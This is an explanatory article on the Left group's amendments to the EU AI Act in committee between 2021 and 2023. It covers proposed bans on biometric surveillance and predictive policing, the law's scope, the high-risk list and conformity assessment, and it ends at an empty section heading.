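# The Left group and the EU AI Act in committee, 2021–2023

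## The proposal, the two committees and The Left's part in them

The Artificial Intelligence Act is the European Union's general law on AI. The European Commission, the EU's executive, published the first draft (the proposal) in April 2021. The European Parliament, which EU citizens elect, and the Council, which represents the national governments, then had to agree on a final text. Parliament works out its position in committee. The Internal Market and Consumer Protection committee (IMCO) and the Civil Liberties, Justice and Home Affairs committee (LIBE) jointly led its work on this law. On 11 May 2023, the two committees adopted an amended version of the Act (the committee text).

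Members of the Parliament sit by political group, not by country. The largest groups in those years were the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), the Socialists and Democrats (the Socialists) and the liberal Renew Europe. The Left, also called GUE/NGL, was the smallest. It had 37 of 705 members in March 2024, according to the roll-call data on HowTheyVote.eu's page *Artificial Intelligence Act*. It wanted a much stricter law than the Commission did, and its members tabled several hundred amendments to get one.

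### The Commission's proposal

The proposal classified AI systems mainly by their use. Article 5 prohibited a few practices, including social scoring by public authorities and, with exceptions, live face recognition by police in public places. High-risk systems were either safety parts of products that EU law already regulated, such as machinery, or systems with uses listed in Annex III. That list covered eight areas, including education, employment, policing and migration. The Commission could add uses later, but only within those areas.

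A high-risk system could go on the market if its provider, meaning whoever develops and sells it, met requirements on risk management, training data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. A conformity assessment checked compliance, and for most Annex III uses the provider carried it out itself. The proposal used "user" to mean the body that puts a system to work, such as an employer or a police force. Users had lighter duties, chiefly to follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system's performance. Separate transparency rules in Article 52 required that people be told when they were dealing with a chatbot and that deepfakes be labelled. Most other AI faced no new obligations.

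The proposal did little for affected persons, the people about whom a system decides or helps to decide. It gave them no right to complain to an authority or to have a decision explained, and it did not require users to study a system's effect on people's rights before using it. These gaps followed from the proposal's model, product-safety law, which deals with makers and buyers rather than with people such as rejected job applicants.

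### Who acted for The Left

Four MEPs repeatedly signed the group's amendments: Cornelia Ernst of the German party Die Linke, the Czech communist Kateřina Konečná, Pernando Barrena Arza of the Basque party EH Bildu, and Elena Kountoura of Greece's Syriza. Ernst spoke for The Left's members of both IMCO and LIBE when the committees debated the amendments, according to the European Parliament's Greek-language minutes, *ΠΡΑΚΤΙΚΑ* (2022). The EPP sent a separate speaker for each committee. Konečná voted in the joint committee and in the Transport committee, and later spoke for the group in plenary. Barrena Arza and Kountoura co-signed amendments but did not take part in the final committee vote. Of the four, only Ernst and Barrena Arza proposed deleting the exclusion of military AI.

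The Left had six of the 102 votes at that final vote, according to the committees' report (European Parliament, 2023). Ernst, Konečná, Malin Björk and Anne-Sophie Pelletier voted as full members, and José Gusmão and Miguel Urbán Crespo as substitutes. The Socialists had 23 votes and the Greens 11, so the three groups together were twelve short of a majority and needed support from the liberals or from further right for any demand they shared.

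Parltrack, a site that tracks Parliament's work, lists *368 Amendments of Kateřina KONEČNÁ related to 2021/0106(COD)*, but that total overstates the number for IMCO and LIBE. The first 27 entries, numbered between 80 and 304, concern the Transport committee's advisory opinion. The other 340 or so are for IMCO and LIBE, and some of those are duplicates. Amendments 330 and 332 add the same recital, word for word, and 367 and 368 make the same change to another recital.

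Konečná had little success in the Transport committee. She wanted the high-risk entry on infrastructure to cover telecoms, the internet, finance, and rail and air traffic, but the opinion narrowed it to systems whose failure would directly cause significant harm. The committee adopted the opinion on 12 July 2022 by 37 votes to 1, with Konečná voting against and 4 members abstaining.

### From draft report to compromise

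Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist, led the work for IMCO, and Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, led it for LIBE. They took on the file in December 2021 and presented their first amendments in a draft report on 20 April 2022. Other members had tabled about 3,000 more by June. Margrethe Vestager, an executive vice-president of the Commission, put the figure at 3,300 in the plenary debate of 13 June 2023, transcribed in the European Parliament's *Législation sur l’intelligence artificielle (débat)* (2023).

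The committees discussed all this text in a 59-minute meeting on 30 June 2022. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, MEPs insist on importance of impact assessments* reports the main disputes. The Socialists, with support from several other groups, wanted a fundamental rights impact assessment before anyone used a high-risk system, and Benifei called its absence from the proposal a crucial gap. Axel Voss of the EPP wanted a definition of AI that excluded certain static algorithms, while the Socialist Petar Vitanov wanted the widest possible one. Many speakers also raised bans and regulatory sandboxes, in which firms try out systems under a regulator's supervision. The minutes list Ernst as a speaker but do not record what she said.

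The groups then negotiated compromise amendments, each of which replaces many individual amendments if the committees adopt it. The talks lasted months, and the committees postponed their vote several times. Agence Europe's *European Parliament political groups agree on a common position on future legislation* reported that the groups reached a common position on 27 April 2023. The committees voted two weeks later.

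### What the Act was for

Courts and authorities interpret unclear parts of an EU law according to its purpose, so the wording of Article 1 and of the recitals (the numbered reasons before the articles) can affect how the law is applied.

The proposal's first recital gave its purpose as improving the internal market through uniform rules, and then named a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights as a public interest the law also pursued. The Commission was worried about fragmentation, because some member states had begun to consider their own AI rules and firms might soon face a different law in each country. The proposal's main legal basis, Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, fitted this aim because it lets the EU harmonise national laws for the sake of the single market.

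Through four amendments, The Left sought to make protection from harm the purpose of the Act and to write in the precautionary principle. Amendment 781 would have put a new paragraph at the start of Article 1, and amendments 809, 812 and 813 would have added others further down. The precautionary principle allows authorities to restrict an activity when they have serious grounds to suspect harm, without waiting for proof. For AI, this would tend to shift the burden of proof from the regulator, who must otherwise show that a system is dangerous, to the company that wants to sell it.

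Konečná's recitals took a similar position. Amendment 336 described harm as affecting groups, society as a whole and the environment as well as individuals. Amendment 340 went further and declared that the idea of machines with autonomy of decision conflicts with human dignity and privacy. It still spoke of reconciling AI's potential benefits with the primacy of humans over machines, so the group was not asking Parliament to reject AI.

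The centre-right and the liberals worried instead about overregulation. Voss complained in plenary that the Commission's 2020 white paper had promised both excellence and trust, but that only trust remained, along with many proposals born of fear. He asked for more exemptions for small firms, which would find compliance expensive. His EPP colleague Angelika Winzig wanted legal certainty for developers and businesses. Vlad-Marius Botoş of Renew argued that Europe already trailed other countries in AI and could not risk imposing drastic conditions where they were unnecessary. After the committee vote, Svenja Hahn, who negotiated for Renew in IMCO, welcomed a text that defied "left-wing fantasies of over-regulation" in a statement on the website of the ALDE Party, a European liberal party.

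Vestager took a position between these in the same debate. She argued that people take up a technology when they trust it, so rules that create trust and legal certainty also help AI to develop. This is a good reason for regulation when protection and uptake go together, but a weaker one when they conflict, for instance where employers would happily buy a system that harms the people it monitors. Under The Left's version of Article 1, that harm alone would justify the rule. However, a law with protection as its only stated purpose gives a regulator little reason to consider the benefits lost through a restriction.

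The committees' first recital combines two aims in one sentence, to promote the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy AI and to ensure a high level of protection from its harmful effects. The protection extends to democracy, the rule of law and the environment, and the recital also includes support for innovation and the internal market. The committees also based the Act more broadly on Article 16 of the treaty, which concerns personal data. The Commission had relied on that article only for its rules on live biometric identification by police. The precautionary principle does not appear in recitals 1 to 5, and Konečná told the plenary that precaution was missing from the text.

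### How an amendment falls

The Left's four amendments to Article 1 almost certainly never came to a vote. A committee cannot adopt two different wordings for the same passage, so it votes on them in the order set by a voting list. Once one wording passes, the others "fall", meaning the chair does not put them to the vote.

The European Parliament's 351-page *Draft Voting List on the Draft Report* (2023), dated 8 May, gives the conditions under which each amendment would fall. Well over a hundred would fall if compromise 6, which covered Articles 1 and 2 and the opening recitals, passed. Amendments 781, 809, 812 and 813 were among them. Amendment 781 would also fall if the committees adopted amendment 780, which Benifei and other Socialists had tabled for the same place in the text. Amendments 812 and 813, which were identical, would also fall if the committees adopted amendment 807, by the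 liberals Sophia in 't Veld and Michal Šimečka. Amendment 809 depended on compromise 6 alone. The committee text contains rewritten versions of the recitals in compromise 6, so the compromise evidently passed and all four amendments fell.

The compromise that displaced a fallen amendment may include its content, so a fallen amendment is not the same as a rejected one. Only a comparison of the two texts can show whether a demand entered the committee text in the same words, in substance, or not at all. By this comparison, protection from harm entered in substance, though as one purpose among several, while the precautionary principle did not enter the statement of purpose.

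Even a close match does not prove that The Left caused the change. Amendment 780 came from a group nearly four times as large in the committees, and its first signatory was one of the two lead negotiators. The Left's amendment 788, on another part of Article 1, was identical to amendment 789 by Vitanov and other Socialists. Six sets of members from The Left, the Greens, the Socialists, Renew and the nationalist Identity and Democracy group proposed deleting Article 2(4), an exemption for foreign authorities and international organisations. Campaign organisations also sent their demands to several groups at once, so shared wording may have originated outside Parliament.

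### How the group voted

The committees adopted the whole text by 83 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions. The European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2023) list Ernst, Konečná, Pelletier and Urbán Crespo against, and Björk and Gusmão as abstaining. The Left supplied four of the seven votes against and was the only group without a single vote in favour. Every Socialist and every Green who voted backed the text. (The European Parliament's *AI Act*, a press release on the vote, has 84 in favour; the roll call names 83.)

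This result is sometimes cited with that of a separate vote held the same day, on banning biometric mass surveillance in public spaces. Patrick Breyer's *AI Act* (2023), a release by a Pirate Party member who sat with the Greens, gives the count in that separate vote as 57 to 36, with 10 abstentions.

Konečná gave the group's reasons in plenary on 13 June 2023. She argued that the EU should not aim to be first in the world with rules that lacked ambition. Her main objection concerned work and education. She could think of no case in which using AI to decide on school admissions, job applications or dismissals would not be high-risk, yet the committee text no longer treated these uses as high-risk automatically. It also let employers use AI to monitor staff without their consent. She and Ernst had tabled amendments on such points, and she said she would support the text only if Parliament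 adopted them.

Ernst put more weight on surveillance. She asked for a complete ban on face recognition, in recordings as well as live images, and said the group would accept no law that helped perfect human rights violations at the EU's external borders. Clare Daly, an Irish member of the group, doubted AI's promised benefits altogether. She thought it would mostly serve surveillance and control, and that lawmakers were too quick to follow industry. The group was less isolated on live biometric identification, where it stood with the Socialists, Renew and the Greens against an EPP attempt to allow exceptions, as Agence Europe's *On eve of European Parliament vote on ‘AI Act’, EPP lobbying* reported.

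The next day Parliament approved the text by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. According to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023), the plenary did not change the committees' version, so Konečná's condition was not met.

Parliament passed the final law, after negotiations with the Council, on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. HowTheyVote.eu lists 21 members of The Left against, 4 in favour and 4 abstaining. The group held about one in twenty seats but cast nearly half of the votes against. The figures don't include members' reasons. The Council had by then changed parts of the text, so the objections of June 2023 may explain only some of those 21 votes.

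## Which uses of AI should be banned

Ernst demanded a complete ban on face recognition in his plenary speech. The Left had tabled that ban a year earlier, along with many others, as amendments to Article 5. The Commission's proposal prohibited four practices. The Left's additions would have banned many of the ways governments, employers and schools use AI to judge people.

### The proposal's four bans

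Article 5 prohibited AI that distorts people's behaviour through subliminal techniques or exploits weaknesses linked to age or disability, if it was likely to cause physical or psychological harm. It also prohibited public authorities from social scoring, or rating people's trustworthiness from their behaviour or personality, if the score led to unfavourable treatment in an unrelated context or out of proportion to what they had done.

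The last ban concerned remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance by their faces or other bodily traits. Police could not use it live in publicly accessible places except to search for particular victims of crime, including missing children; to act against an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack; or to look for suspects in any of 32 types of offence, if the maximum sentence was at least three years. A judge or an independent authority had to approve each use, in advance unless the case was urgent. The exceptions applied only in member states that passed a law to allow them.

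This ban did not cover searches of recorded video, use by private companies, or the sale of the systems.

### Whether safeguards are enough

The Left set out its reasons most fully in amendment 1406, which would have let the Commission add more bans. The amendment lists factors for the Commission to consider, none of which is a precondition. One is whether a use conflicts so deeply with a fundamental right that the right loses its value for the person or for society. Others are whether the use violates human dignity, whether the requirements for high-risk systems can reduce the risk enough, and whether people can realistically opt out.

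These tests are based on the claim that safeguards help much less when a system causes harm by working well than when it causes harm through mistakes. Rules on training data, documentation and human oversight make a system more accurate and easier to check. But a camera network that correctly recognises everyone at a demonstration probably deters more people from attending than one that often misidentifies them. The claim is weaker for hiring or credit scoring, where much of the harm comes from biased or inaccurate scores that testing can reduce.

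The EPP defended police exceptions. The European Conservative's *Biometric Surveillance Ban Upheld as EU Parliament Adopts AI Act* reports that it lobbied for live tracking in emergencies such as terrorism and child abduction, and that its Dutch member Jeroen Lenaers called the provisions necessary for effective policing. The Socialist Petar Vitanov accused the party of going back on what the committees had agreed. These emergencies are serious, and a total ban would do real harm in them. But police can only search for an abducted child this way if the cameras and software are already in place, so even a narrow exception requires a system that could watch everyone.

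Opinion on this crossed the usual line between left and right. The European Parliament's *Draft Voting List* (2023) lists ten identical amendments to delete the exception for crime victims. They came from The Left, the Greens, the Socialists and the liberals, but also from Jorge Buxadé Villalba of the Spanish far-right party Vox. Peter Pollák of the EPP co-signed one of them. Three other EPP members, all Swedish, proposed deleting the ban itself (1230).

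Tudorache's position mattered most because he was a lead negotiator. His draft report with Benifei had kept the three police exceptions, but he then co-signed amendments to delete them all. Biometric Update's *EU parliament majority now in favor of banning AI surveillance in public* later reported that Renew had joined the Socialists and Greens in backing a ban. It described this as a U-turn by Tudorache, who had opposed a ban earlier in the year.

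For most other uses, the alternative to a ban was the high-risk list. The Commission had put hiring, school admission, welfare, credit scoring and many border uses on it, which also suited the EPP and Renew members who had warned of overregulation. A good argument for this approach is that a ban removes fair systems along with unfair ones, and the people who would make the decisions instead can also discriminate, often in ways that are harder to test.

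Some Socialists proposed an amendment that would have let member states prohibit or limit AI in the workplace by law or through collective agreements (amendment 1398, in Parltrack's *441 Amendments of Birgit SIPPEL related to 2021/0106(COD)*).

### What The Left wanted to ban

**Remote biometric identification.** Amendment 1238 removed the restriction to police and the distinction between live and recorded images. It prohibited any use of remote biometric identification in publicly accessible places, and the sale of systems that could work there or online.

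The same four members also tabled amendments 1374 and 1392, which kept the proposal's authorisation procedure for live identification by police and extended it to online spaces. These amendments only make sense if some police use remains legal, so they were alternatives to 1238. All four members proposed deleting the exception for suspects (1276 and 1278), but only Barrena Arza and Ernst proposed deleting the other two exceptions.

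Amendment 1187 extended the ban on social scoring to private actors. Amendments 1205 and 1216 removed the two conditions about unfavourable treatment, so that scoring would be illegal whatever its consequences. Amendment 1193, an alternative, listed the subjects of forbidden scores, including education, housing, health and movements.

The identically worded Amendments 1321 and 1337 prohibited emotion recognition outright. Amendment 1293 allowed it for health, research or "other exceptional purposes", subject to regulatory review and the person's informed consent. The two versions differed substantially, because "other exceptional purposes" could have allowed many uses.

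Biometric categorisation systems sort people into groups by their bodily traits. Amendment 1326 banned their use in public places, workplaces and education. Amendment 1327 instead banned sorting people anywhere by sensitive characteristics, including gender, ethnic origin, migration status, class, disability and trade union membership.

**Scraped face databases.** Amendments 1309 and 1333 banned the building of biometric databases from images collected in bulk from social media or security cameras.

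Amendment 1302 proposed banning predictive policing, meaning police forecasts of crime based on profiles of people, groups or places. Amendment 1331 extended the ban to courts and other authorities working with the police, and Amendment 1338 stated the ban in one short sentence.

**Migration.** Amendment 1301 banned the use of AI by border and asylum authorities to profile people or assess the risk they pose, except to identify their need for care and support. Amendments 1324 and 1335 banned migration forecasts that were used to stop people crossing borders or could foreseeably lead to people being stopped. This wording is broad enough that it could ban a forecast made to prepare enough shelter, if border guards were likely to receive the same figures.

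Amendment 1283 banned AI for school admission and student assessment, for recruitment, promotion and dismissal, for decisions on welfare and essential private services, and for credit scoring. Much of its wording repeats entries on the Commission's high-risk list, so in effect it banned uses that the Commission had proposed to regulate. It also kept the Commission's exemption for small providers who score credit for their own use. Amendment 1341 banned nearly the same uses without that exemption, and left out 1283's clauses on migration and lie detectors. Under the European Parliament's voting list, 1341 would fall if 1283 passed.

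### What entered the committee text

The committees voted on Article 5 in two main parts. Compromise 11A covered remote biometric identification and compromise 11 covered nearly everything else. The Left's amendments lapsed when one or the other was adopted. The table compares the amendments with Article 5 in the European Parliament's *Report on the proposal for a regulation* (2023).

| Use | The Left's amendments | Article 5 of the committee text | Result |
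|---|---|---|---|
| Remote biometric identification | 1238 | Bans all live use in public places; allows searches of recordings only for serious crimes, with a judge's prior approval; no ban on sale or on use online | Entered in part |
| Social scoring | 1187 | Covers private actors, but keeps the conditions about unfavourable treatment | Entered in part |
| Emotion recognition | 1293, 1321, 1337 | Bans it in policing, border management, workplaces and education | Entered in part |
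| Biometric categorisation in certain places | 1326 | No separate ban | Absent |
| Biometric categorisation by sensitive traits | 1327 | Bans it, except for approved therapy with consent | Entered in part |
| Scraped face databases | 1309, 1333 | Bans AI systems that build them | Entered, for faces only |
| Predictive policing | 1302, 1331, 1338 | Bans forecasts based on profiling, personality or past crimes | Entered |
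| Migration profiling and forecasting | 1301, 1324, 1335 | No ban | Absent |
| School, work, welfare and credit | 1283, 1341 | No ban | Absent |
| Power to add bans later | 1406 | No such power | Absent |

The committees gave The Left most of what it wanted on live identification, banning it for everyone with no exceptions. The main difference was over searches of recordings. The Left's amendment 1238 allowed none, while the committees allowed them for prosecuting serious crimes. eucrim, a journal of European criminal law, also gives this as the only exception in Parliament's position.

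The ban on predictive policing was broader than 1302 in some respects, since it was not limited to police and also covered administrative offences. It is less clear how far the ban covered systems that rank neighbourhoods by expected crime. Computer Weekly reported a complete ban that included place-based systems, but the wording mentions a person's location as one of the characteristics in a profile, so a system that scores streets without profiling anyone might not have been covered.

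The committees then deleted two entries on predictive policing from the high-risk list in Annex III, because a use cannot be both prohibited and allowed under conditions. They kept the entries on profiling in criminal investigations and on searching large data sets for hidden patterns, two police uses that The Left had also wanted to ban (1310 and 1314).

Amendment 1406 raised a constitutional problem as well as a political one. Under the EU treaties, the Commission may change only non-essential parts of a law on its own. Deciding which technologies to prohibit is arguably essential, so a court might have struck down the Commission's power to do so.

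### The scraping ban from amendment to law

Scraping means copying material from websites automatically and in bulk. The American company Clearview AI had used it to collect billions of photographs, and sold police forces a tool that matched a face against those photographs. The proposal did not specifically ban this.

Amendments 1309 and 1333 would have prohibited "the creation or expansion of facial recognition or other biometric databases" through social media profiles, security cameras or "equivalent methods". They applied to any biometric data, so databases of voices or of the way people walk would also have been illegal. Neither amendment had an exception.

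The committee text kept The Left's word "untargeted" and its reference to creating or expanding a database, but changed the scope of the ban. It covered only facial images, which left out voices and gait. It widened the ban from social media profiles to the whole internet. It also prohibited the sale and use of AI systems that build such databases, whereas The Left had proposed banning the building of the databases, so someone who collected the images with non-AI software might fall outside the committees' version.

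The negotiations with the Council hardly altered this wording, and the ban is one of the few demands of The Left that reached the final law nearly intact. It is now Article 5(1)(e) of the Act and has applied since 2 February 2025. A company that breaks it risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### How far the bans were The Left's own

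Other groups had tabled much the same ban on scraping. Amendment 1288, from Vitanov, Sippel, Benifei and other Socialists, differs from The Left's by only a few words. The voting list groups it with 1287, from the liberals, and 1336, from the Greens, in one sequence of alternatives. Because Benifei signed it, the Socialist version is at least as likely as The Left's to be a source for the committee text.

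The same is true of most of the successful bans. On remote identification, the Socialists' amendment 1244 went further than The Left by also covering private spaces. The Socialists' amendment 1380 banned categorisation by sensitive traits in terms close to amendment 1327. The ban on predictive policing was already in the European Parliament's draft report of April 2022, before The Left tabled its amendments. On emotion recognition, the voting list groups The Left's outright ban with amendments 1295 from the Greens and 1299 from the liberals.

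Some of these ideas had appeared even earlier, in a joint opinion of June 2021 in which the EU's data protection authorities called for bans on biometric recognition in public places, categorisation by sensitive traits and most emotion recognition.

The Left's proposed ban on AI in schools, hiring, welfare and credit scoring is the clearest example of a demand with little support elsewhere. The Socialist amendments that Sippel signed contain no similar ban, and apart from the compromise, the only text that would have made amendment 1341 fall was The Left's own amendment 1283. By the plenary debate, Konečná herself was asking only for AI in education and employment to be automatically classified as high-risk.

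Support from other groups was not always enough. The Socialists' amendments 1322 and 1328 match The Left's migration bans almost word for word, and two Green amendments (1323 and 1329) appear in the same sequence on the voting list. None of these proposals entered the compromise on Article 5, and the three groups did not have enough votes to defeat it on their own.

A statement that EUbusiness (2023) published on the day of the plenary vote called Parliament's position "in many ways a win for fundamental rights" and praised the bans on biometric surveillance and predictive policing. Amnesty International welcomed the ban on facial recognition the same day, but said in the title of its press release that Parliament had left migrants, refugees and asylum seekers at risk. The committee text gave them some protection by banning emotion recognition in border management, but it still allowed authorities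 to use AI to assess the risk a traveller posed, under the rules for high-risk systems.

### Article 5 in late 2026

The final law is much weaker on police surveillance. Article 5 again bans live identification only when police use it and allows three exceptions: certain victims and missing persons, threats to life or of terrorism, and suspects in listed crimes with a maximum sentence of at least four years. Each use needs approval from a judge or an independent authority. These rules are closer to the procedure that The Left kept in amendments 1374 and 1392 than to its ban in amendment 1238.

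Article 5 no longer covers searches of recordings. A separate article requires authorisation for many of these searches, but police may request it up to 48 hours after a search starts. The article also forbids untargeted searches with no link to a crime, but the crime does not have to be serious. Patrick Breyer objected that the final talks had allowed facial recognition on camera recordings for petty offences.

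Several other bans survive in narrower form. The ban on predictive policing applies only when a forecast about a person is based solely on profiling or personality traits. The ban on emotion recognition covers work and education, except for medical or safety reasons, but no longer covers policing or borders. The ban on biometric categorisation covers race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, and sex life or sexual orientation. It does not mention gender, disability or migration status, which were all in 1327. The ban on social scoring still covers private actors, as The Left had asked, subject to the conditions about unfavourable treatment. The Commission must review the list of bans every year, but only Parliament and the Council can change it.

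The EU amended the Act in 2026 through a law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records the amendments Parliament took into negotiations on that law in March. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has also banned AI-generated child sexual abuse material and, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026), AI apps that produce fake nude images of real people. The Left's amendments to Article 5 had not included such a ban. The Act still lacks the bans the group wanted on migration profiling and on AI in admissions, hiring, welfare and credit scoring.

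## Which systems the law should cover and treat as high-risk

Every version of the Act allowed most of the AI that affects people's lives. The rules for such a system depend first on whether the Act applies to whoever makes or uses it, and then on whether the system counts as high-risk. The Left tried to widen both the Act's scope and the high-risk category, and had more success with the list of high-risk uses than with the general rules around it.

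### Who and what the Act covers

The proposal exempted AI developed or used exclusively for military purposes. Barrena Arza and Ernst proposed deleting the exemption in amendments 865 and 866, but the committees kept it. The usual argument for the exemption is that defence is mainly a national responsibility and the EU has little power to legislate on it. Because of the word "exclusively", the exemption did not cover a drone sold to both an army and a border force.

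The proposal had no exemption for national security, though the Council was already discussing one. Amendment 873 would have limited any such exemption in advance, so that EU law still applied to every activity it already governed. The committees added neither the exemption nor the limit. The final law exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even when a private company does the work.

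Amendment 839 stated that the Act applied to EU institutions and agencies. The proposal already said so in a recital, so the amendment would mainly have added certainty. The committees did not put this sentence into Article 2, but they named EU agencies in the high-risk entries on policing and migration. Those entries clearly covered Europol and Frontex, the EU's police and border agencies.

The proposal left a bigger gap in its coverage of the EU's large migration and police databases. These include the Schengen Information System, which holds alerts on people and objects, and Eurodac, which stores asylum seekers' fingerprints. Article 83 exempted AI components that were in service before a cut-off date, unless a change to a database's own law significantly altered them. Amendment 2947 would have removed this exemption, and 2951 would have deleted a sentence that 2947 made redundant. The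 committees instead gave operators of existing components four years to comply. The final law gives them until the end of 2030.

The committees also accepted parts of three other demands:

- **Exports:** Amendment 817 covered every provider with its main establishment in the EU. The committees covered EU-based providers that sell abroad only if Article 5 bans the system at home.
- **Foreign authorities:** The Left wanted to delete their exemption (880). The committees kept it for countries and organisations whose data protection the Commission has approved, or that have an agreement with the EU containing adequate safeguards.
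- **National law:** Amendment 894 let member states pass stricter rules to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. The committees allowed this only for rules that protect workers.

They also exempted research done before a product reaches the market, and most free and open-source components. The liberal negotiator Svenja Hahn had asked for a research exemption in amendment 399, as Parltrack's *363 Amendments of Svenja HAHN related to 2021/0106(COD)* (2022) records.

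### The proposal's two routes to high-risk status

The first route, in Article 6(1), came from product-safety law. It covered AI that was a product, or a safety component of a product, regulated by the EU laws listed in Annex II, such as those on machinery, toys and medical devices. Those laws also had to require an outside body to check the product. An AI safety component in a toy that the manufacturer could check itself was therefore not high-risk.

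Under the second route, any system intended for a use listed in Annex III was automatically high-risk, however well it worked and however small its part in a decision. This made the rule easy to apply, but it also made the wording of each entry very important.

### The Left's wider tests

Amendment 1416 would have made a system high-risk if it met either of the two product conditions. The toy component would have qualified because it met the first. Amendment 1432 added use by a public authority as a further condition. If both amendments had passed, meeting any one condition would have been enough, so any AI system used by a public authority would have been high-risk.

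Amendment 1450 covered systems used each month by more than 20 million EU citizens or half of a member state's population. It also covered systems that affected more than 20 million of their users' customers or beneficiaries. However, it exempted systems "placed onto the market", which would have excluded nearly every commercial product. This looks like a drafting error, since Konečná's version for the Transport committee (Amendment 166) exempted only systems supplied by a public authority.

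Two more tests depended on who was affected. Amendment 1453 covered all systems affecting employees in their employment or training, and 1454 covered systems likely to interact with children. According to the explanatory statement in the European Parliament's report, the lead negotiators wanted to classify AI that influences or shapes children's development as high-risk, but the committees' Annex III has no such entry.

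In amendment 1455, tabled months before ChatGPT appeared, The Left proposed treating every system with "indeterminate uses" as high-risk. These were systems whose providers had not set specific and limited purposes for them, which would have included most of what people now call general-purpose AI. Hahn proposed nearly the opposite in amendment 404. She argued that such a system has no intended purpose until someone adapts it, so its original provider should meet only the rules on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Whoever adapted it for a regulated use would take on the other duties. But a company that buys a model to adapt usually cannot inspect or correct its training. The committees chose a third approach, with separate duties for providers of "foundation models", which are trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks.

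Amendment 1434 replaced the reference to Annex III with an open test of whether a specific use posed a risk to fundamental rights. Amendment 1448 restored the reference in a separate paragraph. The user would identify the risk through an impact assessment, and a provider who was unsure would have to treat the system as high-risk. But a provider must meet the requirements before selling a system, and a user would normally assess it after choosing it, so a product could become high-risk after it went on sale.

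The main objection to these tests is that they would classify too many systems as high-risk. A town hall's spam filter would qualify because a public authority uses it, and a chess program because it is likely to interact with children. Neither needs the full set of documents and controls, and a regulator who has to supervise both has less time for a system that decides who gets housing. The rule for doubtful cases is easier to defend, because wrongly classifying a harmless system as high-risk costs its provider money, while missing a harmful one hurts people who had no say in the classification.

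The committees added none of the tests to Article 6. They kept both product conditions and narrowed the second, so that only outside checks related to health and safety counted. Their closest change to 1450 was a new Annex III entry on systems that recommend posts on very large social media platforms, which EU law defines as those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

### Changing the list later

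The Left got more of what it wanted on Article 7. Its Amendments 1461 and 1472 proposed letting the Commission add uses outside the eight areas of Annex III, and the committee text allowed this. The committee text also let the Commission remove uses, which The Left had not requested.

Three of The Left's criteria for these decisions appear almost word for word in the committee text: a system's general capabilities (1543), the means available to control and correct it (1544), and its potential for misuse (1545). The committees added another criterion, the size and likelihood of a system's benefits, which can weigh against treating it as high-risk. They also adopted, with small changes, amendment 2996, which required a participative method for evaluating risk.

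### Additions to Annex III

The Left's amendments to Annex III, which Parltrack reproduces, often replaced "intended to be used" with "are or may be used". Providers decide what their products are intended for, so the change was meant to stop them from avoiding the high-risk list by describing a product narrowly. The committees kept the Commission's wording.

| Use | The Left's amendments | Annex III of the committee text |
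|---|---|---|
| Biometric identification | 3064, 3068 | Covers all of it except what Article 5 bans |
| Biometric verification, such as a face scan to open a door | 3076 | Expressly excluded |
| Categorising people by biometric data | 3082 | Covers inferences about personal characteristics, including emotions |
| Medical diagnosis from biometric data | 3081 | No separate entry |
| Detecting a person's presence at work, in education or at borders | 3084 | No separate entry |
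| Monitoring alertness or compliance with safety measures | 3086 | No separate entry |
| Access to essential services | 3122 | Covers public authorities, but not private companies |
| Border surveillance | 3227 | Covers detection of people, but not objects |
| Migration forecasting | 3219 | Covered |

The committees listed more biometric systems as high-risk than the Commission, which had listed only remote identification. Their entry on personal characteristics might also have covered some medical diagnosis and alertness monitoring, depending on how a court read the term.

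Amendment 3122 extended the entry on public benefits to private services, including housing, electricity, heating, finance, insurance and internet access. It also covered systems that predict whether people are using a service lawfully, such as those that flag benefit claimants for suspected fraud. The committees included most of the named services but kept the entry limited to public authorities and their contractors, so it would not have covered a private landlord's tenant-screening software. They gave health and life insurance a separate entry, which also covered private insurers.

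The closest matches are in point 7, on migration. Amendment 3219 listed systems that forecast "trends related to migration, movement and border crossings". The committee text has almost the same phrase, "trends related to migration movement and border crossing". It also adds EU agencies to the authorities covered, so it is slightly wider than the amendment.

Amendment 3227 listed systems that monitor, surveil or process data in border management to recognise or detect "objects and natural persons". The committees repeated the first part almost exactly and again added EU agencies, but they removed objects and added the identification of people. Both versions would have made a camera tower that picks out walkers near a fence high-risk. Only The Left's would have covered software that tracks just boats, although border forces often find people by finding their boat.

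Two further amendments had smaller effects. The committees' entry on risk assessments of travellers covered contractors, as proposed in amendment 3202. Their entry on asylum applications included checking the "veracity of evidence", a phrase also found in amendment 3212, but left out that amendment's reference to checking applicants' claims. The Left had wanted to ban several of these border uses, so listing them as high-risk was its second choice.

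### Who should check high-risk systems

Under the proposal, providers carried out their own conformity assessment for seven of the eight areas in Annex III. For biometrics, a provider could do so only if it had followed official technical standards or specifications. Otherwise, the assessment had to be done by a notified body, an outside organisation authorised by a member state.

Amendments 1894 and 1950 required an independent assessment for every high-risk system, and 1950 also required its publication. Amendment 2157 required assessment by a notified body only for biometrics, education and employment, while 2163 deleted the option of self-assessment from the same article. If the committees had passed all four, one part of the law would have required independent assessment for all high-risk systems and another for only some of them.

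The argument for outside checks is that a provider has a financial interest in passing its own product. Many harms from these systems are also hard for a customer to notice. For example, an employer who buys a biased hiring tool sees only the candidates it recommends.

The main arguments against requiring outside checks were cost and capacity. The Commission's explanatory memorandum estimated that compliance would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, and that verification could add €3,000 to €7,500. Outside checks could therefore double the cost of compliance, which matters most to small firms. The Commission also thought that professional certifiers lacked experience with AI outside product safety, and wanted to limit their role at first. If every provider had needed a certificate before there were enough competent certifiers, useful systems would have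 been delayed along with harmful ones.

The committees kept self-assessment. They cut the maximum life of a notified body's certificate from five years to four and required lower fees for small firms. The Commission could still extend outside checks to other areas after considering whether notified bodies had enough capacity. The final law keeps the division between biometrics and the other areas.

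### The significant-risk condition

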